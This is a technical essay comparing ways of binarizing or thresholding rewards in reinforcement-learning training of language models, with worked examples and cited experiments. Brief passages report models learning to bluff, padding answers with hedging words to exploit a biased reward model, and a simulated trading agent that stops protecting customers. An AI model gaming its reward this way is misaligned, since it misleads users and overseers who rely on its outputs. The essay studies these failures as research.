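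Training on a thresholded reward can raise expected reward faster than training on the original reward. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analysed methods that label some attempts as successes and train the model to imitate them. The first step of such training goes in the same direction as a REINFORCE update with a pass/fail reward. Russo proved that the benefit of a threshold depends on how sharply it separates the available options and how well the options' success rates correlate with their true values.

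In Russo's example, the model chooses among 100 options. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. With a success threshold of 0.75, the reliable option succeeds 97% of the time and the most volatile kind of option 38% of the time. The ratio of their success rates is about 2.5, compared with 1.8 for their expected rewards, so the threshold speeds up learning. A threshold at the mean, about 0.5, gives a ratio of 2. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the most volatile kind 14%, so training shifts toward the volatile kind.

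For types A and B, the correlation in Russo's formula is −1. Imitating only the attempts that beat the mean of 0.7 would lower B's share from 50% to 20%, while imitating attempts in proportion to their rewards would raise it to 71%.

Russo also describes a binary label that doesn't change what training aims for. Each response is labeled a success at random, with probability equal to its reward, so a response that scores 0.90 counts as a success nine times in ten. The average label then equals the reward, so maximizing the average label also maximizes the reward. However, the random draw adds noise. For the group of eight, random labels have an efficiency of 0.19, about half that of the mean split.

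## Noisy rewards: when the split adds error and when it removes it

Reward models and automatic raters make errors. Splitting at the group mean magnifies small errors that move a rollout across the mean, but it limits the effect of large ones, because a rollout far above the mean gets +1 whether its reward is overestimated by a little or a lot.

### Near-tied groups

Suppose eight rollouts have rewards from 0.501 to 0.508, in steps of 0.001. Their mean is 0.5045 and their standard deviation is 0.0023. The table shows the four rollouts above the mean and their weights. The four below the mean get the same weights with a minus sign.

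| Reward | Centred advantage | Standardized advantage | Mean split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.508 | 0.0035 | 1.53 | +1 |
| 0.507 | 0.0025 | 1.09 | +1 |
| 0.506 | 0.0015 | 0.65 | +1 |
| 0.505 | 0.0005 | 0.22 | +1 |

With centred advantages, this group hardly affects the update, because its weights are typically about 95 times smaller than those of the earlier group of eight, whose rewards ran from 0.05 to 0.90. The split and standardization both erase that difference. Standardization gives the 0.508 response almost as much weight as it gave the 0.90 response (1.72). Binary labels and ordinary GRPO therefore both inflate near-ties, but the split also gives the 0.505 response as much weight as the 0.508 one.

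With two rollouts per prompt, the two schemes are identical. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that for larger groups, standardization adds a distortion that varies irregularly with group size. The paper uses advantages without dividing by the standard deviation.

Inflated gaps can change what a model learns to do. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when training teaches a model to bluff. Suppose a valid attempt earns barely more than not attempting. In a group whose attempts are all valid, that small gap is the only difference in reward. Dividing by the small spread turns it into a large push toward attempting, and a mean split would do the same.

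*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows how much standardization can inflate a small reward when a model recommends lists of items. An item's reward can be the share of human responders who named it. If one list in a group of eight hits an item that only one of 40 responders named, and the other lists hit nothing, standardization gives that hit the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named. In one run with a small Llama model, training on these fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps, and the KL divergence, which measures the model's drift from its starting point, rose from 0.6 to 47. A different model trained normally once the researchers had added a length control, so they describe the fortyfold inflation as a worst case.

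They chose a binary reward instead, which counts an item as a hit if any responder named it. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation of such a reward lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it can't inflate differences by much. This protection depends on a fixed rule for success. Splitting the fractional rewards at their group mean would not provide it, because the reward from the lone vote out of 40 would lie above the mean and become a full +1.

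*RAGEN-2* proves that, with standardized advantages, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. All else equal, a prompt whose rewards have a tenth of the standard deviation has a hundred times the minimum noise.

Centring avoids this inflation, but it helps only when the errors are small. If eight responses are equally good and the rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the observed rewards will be about as spread out as in a group with real differences. With any of the three kinds of advantage, the policy then trains on noise about as strongly as it would on real differences.

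### Errors close to the mean

We treat the rewards in the earlier group of eight as the true qualities and assume that the grader adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. If we ignore the error in the group mean, the labels behave as follows.

| True quality | Chance of the wrong label | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | almost 0 | +1.00 |
| 0.62 | 3% | +0.94 |
| 0.58 | 14% | +0.73 |
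| 0.55 | 31% | +0.38 |
| 0.52 | 46% | −0.08 |
| 0.50 | 31% | −0.38 |
| 0.48 | 18% | −0.63 |
| 0.05 | almost 0 | −1.00 |

Most of the wrong labels go to responses close to average, where a wrong push does little harm to the expected reward. On average, the errors even restore some of the gradation that the split removed. Without them, the 0.55 and 0.62 responses would always get the same label, but with them the better one gets +1 more often. In any single update, though, the 0.52 response still gets a full +1 or −1, with close to even odds of each.

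Wrong labels cost more when the underlying question is whether an answer is correct. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with a pass/fail grader that sometimes errs. The gap between the average standardized advantage of correct answers and that of incorrect ones is

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

where δ_FN is the share of correct answers that the grader fails, δ_FP is the share of incorrect answers that it passes, and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If half the answers are correct and the grader errs on 10% of each kind, the gap falls from 2.0 to 1.6. By the signal-to-noise formula derived earlier, this has the same effect as discarding 36% of the rollouts. At a J of zero the model learns nothing from any number of rollouts, and below zero it learns to prefer incorrect answers.

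*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also found that flipped labels weaken the advantages. It proved that the policy can still improve, but training is less efficient and converges to a worse policy than with clean labels.

### Errors far from the mean

Suppose a reward model with no upper limit on its scores mistakenly gives the worst response in the group of eight a 3.00 instead of 0.05. The group mean rises from 0.525 to 0.894. The bad response gets a standardized advantage of 2.61, and the excellent response, which scored 0.90, gets 0.01. A mean split gives both responses +1.

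The misscored response accounts for 85% of the group's summed squared weights with either graded advantage, but only an eighth with binary labels. The split still pushes the model toward this bad response. The mistake also raises the mean, so the responses with rewards of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55 now get −1.

Standardization also caps advantages, at 2.65 in a group of eight, however large the reward error. But an outlier near that cap inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences among the other seven responses, while the split leaves those seven at full weight.

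### When capping is worth its cost

The signal-to-noise analysis can show when the protection from extreme errors outweighs the lost detail. Write the observed reward as r = q + ε, where q is the true quality and ε an independent error with variance v, distributed symmetrically around zero. As before, s is a rollout's gradient along one direction. It now depends on the true quality:

$$s = \beta\,(q-\mu) + e$$

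Assume first that the errors are much larger than the real differences in quality. With centred advantages, the signal is β Var(q). The variance of a rollout's contribution is close to σ_e² v, because most of the variation in the rewards is error.

For the split, consider a response whose quality is a small distance δ above the cut. It gets the wrong label only if its error is below −δ. If p(0) is the probability density of the errors at zero, the average label is

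$$1 - 2P(\varepsilon < -\delta) \approx 2\,p(0)\,\delta$$

The signal is therefore 2p(0) β Var(q). The labels have a variance of 1, so a rollout's contribution has a variance of σ_e². Dividing the two squared signal-to-noise ratios gives the split's efficiency relative to centred advantages:

$$4\,p(0)^2\,v$$

Statistics textbooks give the same expression for the efficiency of a sample's median relative to its mean. It is 0.64 for normal errors, 1/3 for uniform errors, and 2 for errors with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. With Laplace errors, training with centred advantages would need twice as many rollouts as training with the split.

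In Gelman and Park's comparison, the split's efficiency was only 0.50 when the rewards themselves had a Laplace distribution. This seems to contradict the result for grading errors with the same distribution, but the extreme rewards in their comparison reflected excellent and terrible responses, which are the most useful part of a group, rather than large grading errors, which are the most harmful. A developer can't distinguish the two cases from the shape of the observed rewards, but can do so by grading the same responses several times.

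The result for Laplace errors also assumes that error is much larger than true quality. If true quality is normally distributed, the formula is exact at every level of error, provided that p(0) and v describe the observed rewards instead of the errors alone. The table shows the formula's results for several cases. In the last two rows, most scores are exactly right, but a few contain a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is ten times that of true quality.

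| Errors in the scores | Share of observed variance due to error | Efficiency of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | any | 0.64 |
| Laplace | 50% | 0.73 |
| Laplace | 80% | 0.95 |
| Laplace | 90% | 1.13 |
| Laplace | nearly 100% | 2.00 |
| Gross errors in 1% of scores | 50% | 1.25 |
| Gross errors in 5% of scores | 83% | 3.48 |

With Laplace errors, the split breaks even only when error makes up about 84% of the observed variance, and a reward that noisy is a bad basis for training under any scheme. Rare, gross errors favor the split much more strongly, since one wildly wrong score in a hundred is enough to make it the better choice.

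But a developer can limit extreme scores without reducing all rewards to two values. If the algorithm clips rewards at two standard deviations of true quality from the mean, the efficiency is 1.89 with 1% gross errors and 4.77 with 5%, compared with 1.25 and 3.48 for the split. With no errors, clipping has an efficiency of 0.99, compared with 0.64 for the split. Ranking the rewards also limits outliers. The split's weights are optimal in the limit where Laplace errors are far larger than differences in quality. With gross errors, however, the split helps only because it limits extreme scores, and using binary labels loses part of that benefit.

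*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests a smooth cap, an S-shaped function centred on a threshold. With the threshold at 3, scores of 0.9 and 1 become almost equal, while 1 and 5 stay far apart. The researchers added normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the rewards that steered a model's word choices, then scored the resulting text with the original rewards. Text steered by shaped rewards averaged 3.31 and 3.40 in two settings, compared with 3.14 and 3.31 for text steered by unshaped rewards. The noise lowered the shaped averages by at most 0.02. This is only indirect evidence about policy gradients, because the rewards steered a finished model and did not train one.

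### False distinctions between equally good responses

Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, make the most direct case for coarser rewards. They argue that reward models give different scores to responses of equal quality, and that training then optimizes for those differences. They measure a reward model's discriminative ability, which is the chance that the better of two responses gets the higher score, and its specificity, which is the chance that two equally good responses get the same score, within some tolerance.

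A continuous score almost never gives two responses the same value, so it can have perfect discriminative ability and still make many false distinctions. To show how a cut can remove them, Viswanathan and colleagues consider a task with only two levels of quality, good and bad. The reward is the centre of the response's class plus an error drawn uniformly from a range of width s. The two centres are s apart, so the score ranges of the two classes touch but don't overlap.

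Let d be the distance from the cut to the centre of the good class, divided by s. If the cut lies below that centre, a good response falls above it with probability 1/2 + d and below it with probability 1/2 − d. Two good responses get different labels when one falls on each side, which happens with probability

$$\max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 - 2d^2\right)$$

A cut midway between the classes has a d of 1/2 and never separates responses of equal quality, but a cut through the centre of the good class separates two equally good responses half the time.

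For a mean split of eight rollouts, the formula's results vary widely with the group's mix of good and bad rollouts. If we ignore noise in the mean, the cut lies midway between the classes only when half the rollouts are good. As the share of good rollouts rises, the mean moves up into the good class's rewards. The last two columns of the table give efficiencies relative to centred advantages, for a model that produces good responses in the same proportion as the group. These efficiencies follow from the signal-to-noise formula if the algorithm centres the labels.

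| Good rollouts out of 8 | Chance that two good rollouts get different labels | Efficiency of the mean split | Efficiency of a midway cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.44 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 0.50 | nothing to learn | nothing to learn |

When seven of eight rollouts are good, the split labels about 2.6 of the good ones −1 on average, the same label as the bad one. If all eight are good, it pushes the model away from half of them. When most rollouts are bad, it labels some of the bad ones +1. The argument for discretizing therefore supports a cut between real levels of quality, and the group mean falls there only when the group is balanced.

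Viswanathan and colleagues extend the theory to normally distributed errors, which make the scores of the two classes overlap. They prove that a midway cut always raises the average of specificity and discriminative ability, however noisy the scores. For example, if the class centres are one standard deviation of the error apart and the tolerance is zero, the cut lowers discriminative ability from 0.76 to 0.48 but raises specificity from 0 to 0.57.

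That average is a poor guide to the policy gradient because it counts a false distinction of 0.001 as heavily as one of 1, while centred advantages weight the first a thousand times less. For equal numbers of good and bad responses, the signal-to-noise formula gives the midway cut an efficiency of 0.73 relative to centred advantages when the classes are one standard deviation apart. The cut becomes more efficient once they are about 2.4 standard deviations apart. So even a well-placed cut helps only if the reward model already separates the classes fairly well.

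### Reward clustering

The method that Viswanathan and colleagues propose is not a two-way split. It groups rewards that the reward model cannot reliably tell apart, and the number of groups depends on the responses:

1. The reward model scores each response four times with dropout, which randomly switches off a small part of the network (2% here). The variation among the four scores gives an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
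2. For every pair of responses, the algorithm calculates the probability that their true rewards differ by less than a chosen amount Δ.
3. It merges responses into a cluster only if this probability is above a second threshold for every pair in the cluster.
4. Each response receives its cluster's rank as its new reward.

For the reward model ArmoRM, Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 0.08 and the probability threshold to 0.8. At these settings, the near-tied group from 0.501 to 0.508 would form one cluster if the repeated scores agreed closely. All the advantages would then be zero, whereas a mean split would produce four labels of +1 and four of −1. The extra scoring increased GRPO's running time by 15%.

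They tested four reward models on a benchmark where a question can have several equally correct answers, and included a median split as a baseline. The table shows the average of specificity and discriminative ability, in percent.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Clustered | Median split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 70.8 | 74.9 | 64.0 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 63.7 |
| GRM | 69.2 | 80.6 | 62.9 |
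| ArmoRM | 64.4 | 70.7 | 62.2 |

The median split did worst for every model, even on a measure that favours coarse rewards. It raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability from 93–99% to about 67%. Correct and incorrect answers are rarely equal in number in this benchmark, so the median often falls inside one of the classes. Splitting at the mean also ignores where the classes divide, though it would not fail in exactly the same cases.

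### Training on clustered rewards

Reward errors can be consistent instead of random, and more rollouts do not average out consistent errors. Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately biased a reward model through its training comparisons. In most pairs, the preferred response followed precise instructions, and in the rest it used hedging words such as "possibly". When hedging was preferred in 20% of the pairs, a policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. It eventually filled its answer to a riddle with "possibly". Training on clustered rewards limited the hedging and preserved performance on the task.

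Clipping extreme rewards did well when 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging but failed badly at 20%. This result limits the earlier argument for clipping, which assumed random errors. A small, steady bonus for hedging is not extreme, so clipping does not remove it.

A mean split could make such a bias worse. If all eight rollouts follow the instructions and some hedge slightly, the bonus for hedging accounts for most of the remaining reward differences. The split turns that bonus into +1 for hedged responses and −1 for confident ones. Clustering can instead put all eight in one group, which removes the incentive to hedge.

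In the main experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. They used the same four reward models, two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and three runs for each combination. They tested the trained models on IFEval (following precise instructions), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). Before training, the model scored 77.5, 77.3 and 47.2 on these tests.

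Of the 24 comparisons between clustered and raw rewards, 10 showed an improvement of more than one standard deviation. The researchers count the other 14 as unchanged and none as worse. The average MATH scores show what lies behind those counts:

| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
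| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Clustering helped most where training on raw scores had made the model worse. Training on ArmoRM's raw scores cut the MATH score by more than half, and clustering recovered much of the loss but left the model below its starting point of 47.2. Skywork V1's raw scores did no such harm, and clustering added between 0.7 and 1.6 points. With Skywork V2, clustering lowered the score from 51.6 to 33.4. This counts as "unchanged" only because one of the three clustered runs failed, which gave the scores a standard deviation of 28.3. In this kind of failure, which also occurred with raw rewards, the model answers examples from its prompt instead of the question.

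These experiments show that removing unreliable distinctions can prevent a weak reward model from ruining a policy. They provide little evidence about splitting at the mean, which keeps an unreliable distinction whenever the two scores fall on opposite sides of the mean. When the score is accurate, as with the overlap between two boxes in the localization task of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, a split has no false distinctions to remove.

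### Several thresholds for an inconsistent rater

Patel and colleagues designed ODRPO, which turns a score from 1 to 10 into a series of pass/fail questions, partly to make training robust to noisy ratings. To measure that noise, they generated eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had the same language model rate every response 16 times. They calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all 16 rounds rank the eight responses identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.614, well below the 0.9 that they consider necessary for stable training. For some responses the ratings had a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the same text could get a 2 in one round and a 10 in another.

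A W of 0.614 over 16 rounds corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two rounds. If roughly that share of the variance comes from real quality, about 41% comes from error. A mean split would then have an efficiency of 0.64 with normal errors and about 0.70 with Laplace errors, so ordinary inconsistency of this size does not justify binary labels.

Patel and colleagues also report excess kurtosis of up to about 10. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for a Laplace distribution. With only 16 ratings, however, one stray rating can produce a value this high. If 15 ratings are identical and the last differs by even one point, the excess kurtosis is 11. The high values are therefore weak evidence of gross errors, and the very large standard deviations are better evidence that some occur.

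ODRPO compares each rating with every threshold separately, so rating a 5 as a 6 changes the result at only one threshold. Patel and colleagues argue that this stops an outlier from corrupting the whole update, but a large error changes the results at many thresholds. Suppose eight responses deserve 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and the rater gives one of the 4s a 10. No other response reaches 8, 9 or 10, so standardizing each threshold's results separately gives the misrated response an advantage of 2.65 at each of those three thresholds. That response accounts for 66% of the group's summed squared weights under basic ODRPO, compared with 60% under GRPO and 12.5% under a mean split.

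Patel and colleagues also weight the questions. Their Gini weighting favours thresholds that about half the group passes, which lowers the error's share to 60%, the same as under GRPO. A variant, Gini-Median, also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median rating. Neither version caps the effect of a gross error the way the split does.

The training results are positive but modest. Patel and colleagues trained two Qwen models with eight rollouts per prompt and tested them on factual grounding, conversation and instruction following. The weighted versions of ODRPO raised the average score by 1.2% to 2.5% over GRPO and by 2.4% to 3.3% over MaxRL, in relative terms. The abstract's larger figures, 14.8% and 7.5%, are the best results on single benchmarks, both against MaxRL. The reward collapsed partway through one GRPO run but kept rising under ODRPO. None of the comparisons tested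 a single split at the group mean.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on noise reduction as the main reason for the gains. They rated each rollout 8, 16 or 32 times and used the most common rating as the reward, which should remove much of the rater's inconsistency. Gini-Median ODRPO's lead over MaxRL on the conversation benchmark grew from 0.040 with one rating to at least 0.052 with 32, but it should have shrunk if ODRPO worked mainly by containing that inconsistency. MaxRL's score rose from 0.532 with one rating to a peak of 0.546 with 16, while Gini-Median ODRPO's rose from 0.572 with one rating to 0.598 with 32. More of ODRPO's advantage may therefore come from how it weights the levels of the scale, which would help even with a consistent rater.

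## Why the group mean can be a poor threshold

The group mean can be a poor threshold even when every reward is accurate. Training on binarized rewards raises the probability of scoring above the threshold, so the choice of threshold affects the training objective as well as the noise in the update. With centred advantages, the choice of baseline mostly affects the noise.

### One extreme reward

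Suppose the worst rollout in the group of eight scored −3.0 instead of 0.05. The mean falls from 0.525 to 0.14, and the other seven rollouts all lie above it. A mean split gives all seven +1, so the 0.48 response gets the same reward as the 0.90 one. Any score below −0.31 would have this effect because it pulls the mean below 0.48. A high outlier can do the opposite. If the best rollout in the original group scored more than 1.66, the other seven would all get −1.

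Standardized advantages lose contrast too, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the outlier grows, the standardized advantages of the other rollouts approach the same value, 0.38 in a group of eight with a very low outlier. With the −3.0 in the group, the 0.90 and 0.48 rollouts have standardized advantages of 0.63 and 0.28, a difference of 0.35, compared with 1.93 without the outlier. Standardization therefore loses most of the contrast between these two rollouts, the mean split loses all of it, and centred advantages keep it at 0.42.

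A median baseline would not solve the problem for a graded method. Li and colleagues prove that if all the rollouts share one divisor, either the outlier's weight grows without limit or the differences among the others vanish. Their method therefore also caps each reward's distance from the baseline. Binary labels are already bounded, so a median split needs no cap. The median of the changed group is still 0.535, and the labels stay the same.

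Whether the mean split has failed here depends on what the −3.0 stands for. If it accurately measures how bad the response was, avoiding such responses is the most valuable thing the policy can learn from this group, and the mean split separates that response from the other seven. If these eight values are the whole distribution, the signal-to-noise formula gives the mean split an efficiency of 0.99 when the algorithm centres the labels and 0.43 when it does not. The median split's efficiency is 0.19, because it gives the −3.0 response the same label as three ordinary ones. The case against the mean is stronger when the size of the penalty is set by convention.

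Crash penalties are often conventions of this kind. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, trained an open-weight model to buy stock for a simulated produce wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. They restored saved states from mornings late in the quarter and had the model play from each one to the end of the quarter four times. One version used RLOO, with the quarter's profit in thousands of dollars as the reward. A run that ended early because of a malformed command or an overlong output received a reward of about −65.

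One crash was enough to give mediocre survivors a large positive advantage. If three runs finish at −20 and the fourth crashes and scores −65, each survivor's RLOO advantage is (−20 + 65)/3, or +15. The average advantage of 26 actual survivors was +15.32, though some had finished more than $3,000 behind the reference, an earlier run from the same morning. Over four updates, the share of runs that reached the end of the quarter fell from 100% to 69%. Bansal and colleagues think these advantages may have encouraged long outputs that narrowly avoided the length limit.

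In their other version, Bansal and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to runs that finished with more profit than the reference and 0 to all others. At least 94% of its runs finished. This does not show that binarization helped, because the two training recipes also normalized advantages differently. The binary reward's threshold also came from outside the group. Splitting the dollar profits at the group mean would have kept the original problem, since a crash at −65 lowers the mean enough to leave ordinary survivors above it.

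One of their groups shows how the two thresholds can differ. Its four runs ended with profits of −$2,725, −$2,883, −$3,725 and −$3,737, and the reference had made −$3,632. The group mean is −$3,268, so both thresholds give the same labels, with two runs on each side. If the last run had crashed at −$65,000, the mean would have been about −$18,600, and the −$3,725 run, in which the model stopped protecting customers against short deliveries, would have received +1 despite doing worse than the reference.

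### Failed answers above the mean

Failed rollouts can also score above the group mean without any outlier, if most of the group fails. Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, studied this problem in a model that rates two computer programs and earns a positive reward for rating the correct one higher. In a batch from early in GRPO training, with 64 prompts and eight rollouts each, 18% of rollouts failed but still had a positive advantage.

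In one of Garg and Venkatesh's examples, the model preferred the wrong program and earned −1. The group mean was −1.125, so this wrong judgement had a centred advantage of +0.125. A group of eight would have this mean if it had one correct judgement at 1, four wrong ones at −1 and three worse ones at −2. The table compares four ways of weighting such a group, including their method, CoRPO (Correctness Relative Policy Optimization).

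| Rollouts | Reward | Centred advantage | Mean split | CoRPO | Split at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | 1 | +2.125 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 wrong | −1 | +0.125 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 worse | −2 | −0.875 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

With centred advantages, the four failures scored −1 wrongly get a small positive weight, but the correct judgement gets 17 times as much as each of them. Splitting at the mean reinforces each of these failures as strongly as the correct judgement.

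CoRPO sets a floor under the baseline:

$$b = \max(R_{\min},\ \bar r)$$

Here R_min is the lowest reward that counts as correct, which is zero in this example. While the group mean is below R_min, every failure gets a negative advantage, and worse failures get more negative ones. Once the mean rises above R_min, CoRPO subtracts the mean from each reward as usual, so a correct answer can still get a negative advantage if its reward is below the mean. In a later version of the paper, the share of samples that used the group mean rose from about 30% early in training to 80%.

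CoRPO's results against GRPO are mixed. Garg and Venkatesh counted a pair of programs as solved if at least one of 16 attempts judged it correctly. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect program, the kind used in training, CoRPO solved 83.2% and GRPO solved 87.1% when the correct program came first, and the two tied when it came second. CoRPO did better on pairs unlike the training data, solving 56.0% against GRPO's 50.0% when both programs were wrong and 95.8% against 89.6% when both were right. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 50 and 48 pairs, so each gain amounts to three more pairs solved.

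The later version shows the same trade-off over time. Halfway through training, CoRPO solved 75.6% of hard coding pairs, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, it had nearly caught up, at 80.9% to GRPO's 81.7%. It also did better on hard mathematics pairs, at 81.2% to 78.8%, although it was trained only on code.

These experiments used graded advantages, so a positive advantage on a failed answer matters less than it seems. Giving a −1 answer a small positive advantage moves the model away from −2 answers, and raising the baseline barely changes the average direction of the update. CoRPO's gains therefore probably come from changes in noise or in the balance between reinforcement and penalty. If rewards are instead binarized at the mean, raising the threshold to zero does change the direction, because training then favours correct answers over wrong ones instead of bad answers over worse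 ones.

### Chance in small groups

The mean of a small group also varies by chance. Suppose that rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that one rollout scores μ + dσ, with d positive. It belongs above the cut, but it lands below the group mean whenever the other G − 1 rewards have a higher average than its own reward. That average is normally distributed around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√(G − 1), so the chance of the wrong label is

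$$1 - \Phi\!\left(d\sqrt{G-1}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.25 and G = 8, the product in the brackets is 0.66 and the chance is 25%. A rollout a quarter of a standard deviation above the true mean therefore lands in the wrong set about one time in four.

Averaged over rollouts at every distance from the mean, the share of wrong labels is arcsin(1/√G)/π. For all but the smallest groups, halving this share takes about four times as many rollouts per group.

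| Group size | Wrong label at 0.25σ | Wrong label at 0.5σ | Wrong labels overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 31% | 25% |
| 4 | 33% | 19% | 17% |
| 8 | 25% | 9% | 12% |
| 16 | 17% | 3% | 8% |
| 64 | 2% | almost 0 | 4% |

Centred advantages have the wrong sign in the same cases, but they are usually small then. For the rollout at 0.25σ in a group of eight, when the sign is wrong, its centred advantage averages about −0.2σ, roughly a quarter of the typical size, while the split gives it a full −1. However, the 36% loss derived earlier already includes this effect.

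In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) measured how often small groups give advantages the wrong sign on mathematics problems. Kim sampled 128 rollouts for each of 250 prompts, drew small groups from them, and compared the sign of each rollout's advantage in the small group with its sign relative to all 128. The two signs disagreed most often in groups of two and four. In a separate test with groups of eight, Kim reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training, and accuracy fell as the share of reversed signs rose. Reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%. That test exaggerates the harm from sampling errors, which mostly affect rollouts near the mean, because it reversed the signs of the best and worst rollouts as often as those of average ones.

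With pass/fail rewards, the group mean always separates passes from failures, but *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how chance can still distort the size of centred advantages. The group mean is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate over all groups, but groups in which every response passes or every response fails contribute nothing to training. If the model passes 10% of the time, the remaining groups have an average pass rate of 17.6% with eight responses per group and 12.3% with 16. This bias makes centred advantages too small for passes on hard prompts, but it doesn't change the labels produced by splitting at the mean.

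### Dependence on the scale

Changing the scale of the rewards can move a rollout across the mean, as squaring the eight rewards did earlier. If four rollouts have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10, their mean is 4, so only the 10 gets +1. If the developer first takes logarithms of the rewards, the threshold is equivalent to 2.78 on the original scale, so the 3 also gets +1.

Suppose four programs run 1, 2, 3 and 10 times as fast as the original. If the reward is the speedup, the mean is 4 and only the fastest program counts as a success. An equally reasonable reward is the share of running time saved, which is 0%, 50%, 67% and 90%. The mean is then 52%, so the second-fastest program also counts as a success. A median split gives +1 to the two fastest programs on either scale.

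Centred advantages also depend on the reward scale, but they change less abruptly. The rollout with a reward of 3 has a centred advantage of −1 on the original scale and +0.08 after taking logarithms, both small compared with the top rollout's +6 and +1.28. Binarizing at the group mean instead gives the rollout with a reward of 3 an advantage of −1 on the original scale and +1 on the log scale.

Some scales should have this influence. If the rewards are profits in dollars and the developer wants the highest average profit, a gain of 10 is worth five gains of 2, and taking logarithms would change the goal. Ratings have no such natural unit. When Garg and Venkatesh replaced their ratings from 0 to 10 with four possible values, CoRPO's average accuracy on coding pairs rose from 37% to 56%, although the share solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 85% to 83%.

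### Choosing a cut-off

The next table applies four cut-offs to variations of the group of eight and counts the rollouts that get +1. The last column uses CoRPO's rule as a cut-off, taking the higher of the group mean and 0.60. The final two rows use pass/fail rewards of 1 and 0.

| Rewards | Mean | Median | Fixed threshold of 0.60 | Mean with a floor of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
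| Worst reward becomes −3.0 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Best reward becomes 3.0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| All rewards rise by 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| All rewards fall by 0.40 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One pass, seven failures | 1 | 1 (seven ties) | 1 | 1 |
| Seven passes, one failure | 7 | 0 (seven ties) | 7 | 7 |

The median resists outliers and changes of scale, but it estimates the center less precisely than the mean when rewards are normally distributed. In a group of eight, a median split mislabels a rollout whose reward is 0.25σ above the population mean 29% of the time, compared with 25% for a mean split.

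The median has a more serious weakness when rewards are pass/fail, because it usually equals one of the two values. As Decugis and colleagues point out, a policy trained with a median baseline then learns only from passes when most rollouts fail, and only from failures when most pass. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) uses this behaviour deliberately and lets the developer choose the pass rate at which the switch happens. Forcing half of the rollouts onto each side would be worse, because it would give identical failures opposite labels.

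Kim's MC-GRPO is the main test of the median in training, but it uses the median as a baseline for graded advantages, not as a threshold. It samples one extra rollout to make the group size odd, subtracts the median reward, and drops the rollout that falls exactly on it. The benefit was largest in small groups. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.0% with four rollouts, but only from 84.5% to 84.6% with eight. The extra rollout alone did not explain the gain, since adding one to GRPO with four rollouts lowered accuracy to 80.4%. Across five combinations of model and dataset, MC-GRPO took 6% to 26% longer to train.

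MC-GRPO also replaces the standard deviation with the median distance from the median, so its experiments do not isolate the effect of the new baseline. When a group has an odd number of rollouts and rewards are pass/fail, more than half the rollouts share the median value. The median distance is therefore zero, which leaves only the small constant added to prevent division by zero as the divisor, and any nonzero advantages become very large.

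A fixed threshold has no sampling error and isn't affected by outliers, but the developer has to know where to put it. Bansal and colleagues set a separate threshold for each starting point, using the profit of an earlier run, and still got no signal from 8 of their 16 groups. In seven of those groups no run beat the threshold, and in the eighth all four did. A fixed threshold also provides no signal once every response passes it.

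Putting a floor under the mean avoids that last problem, since the threshold still rises as the model improves once the group mean exceeds the floor. It also prevents a low outlier from getting failures labeled as successes, though a high outlier can still push good responses below the threshold. The main drawback is that when a whole group fails, a binary split at the floor gives every rollout −1, whereas CoRPO's graded advantages still separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. A developer who wants both the floor's protection and partial credit has to keep some gradation below the floor.

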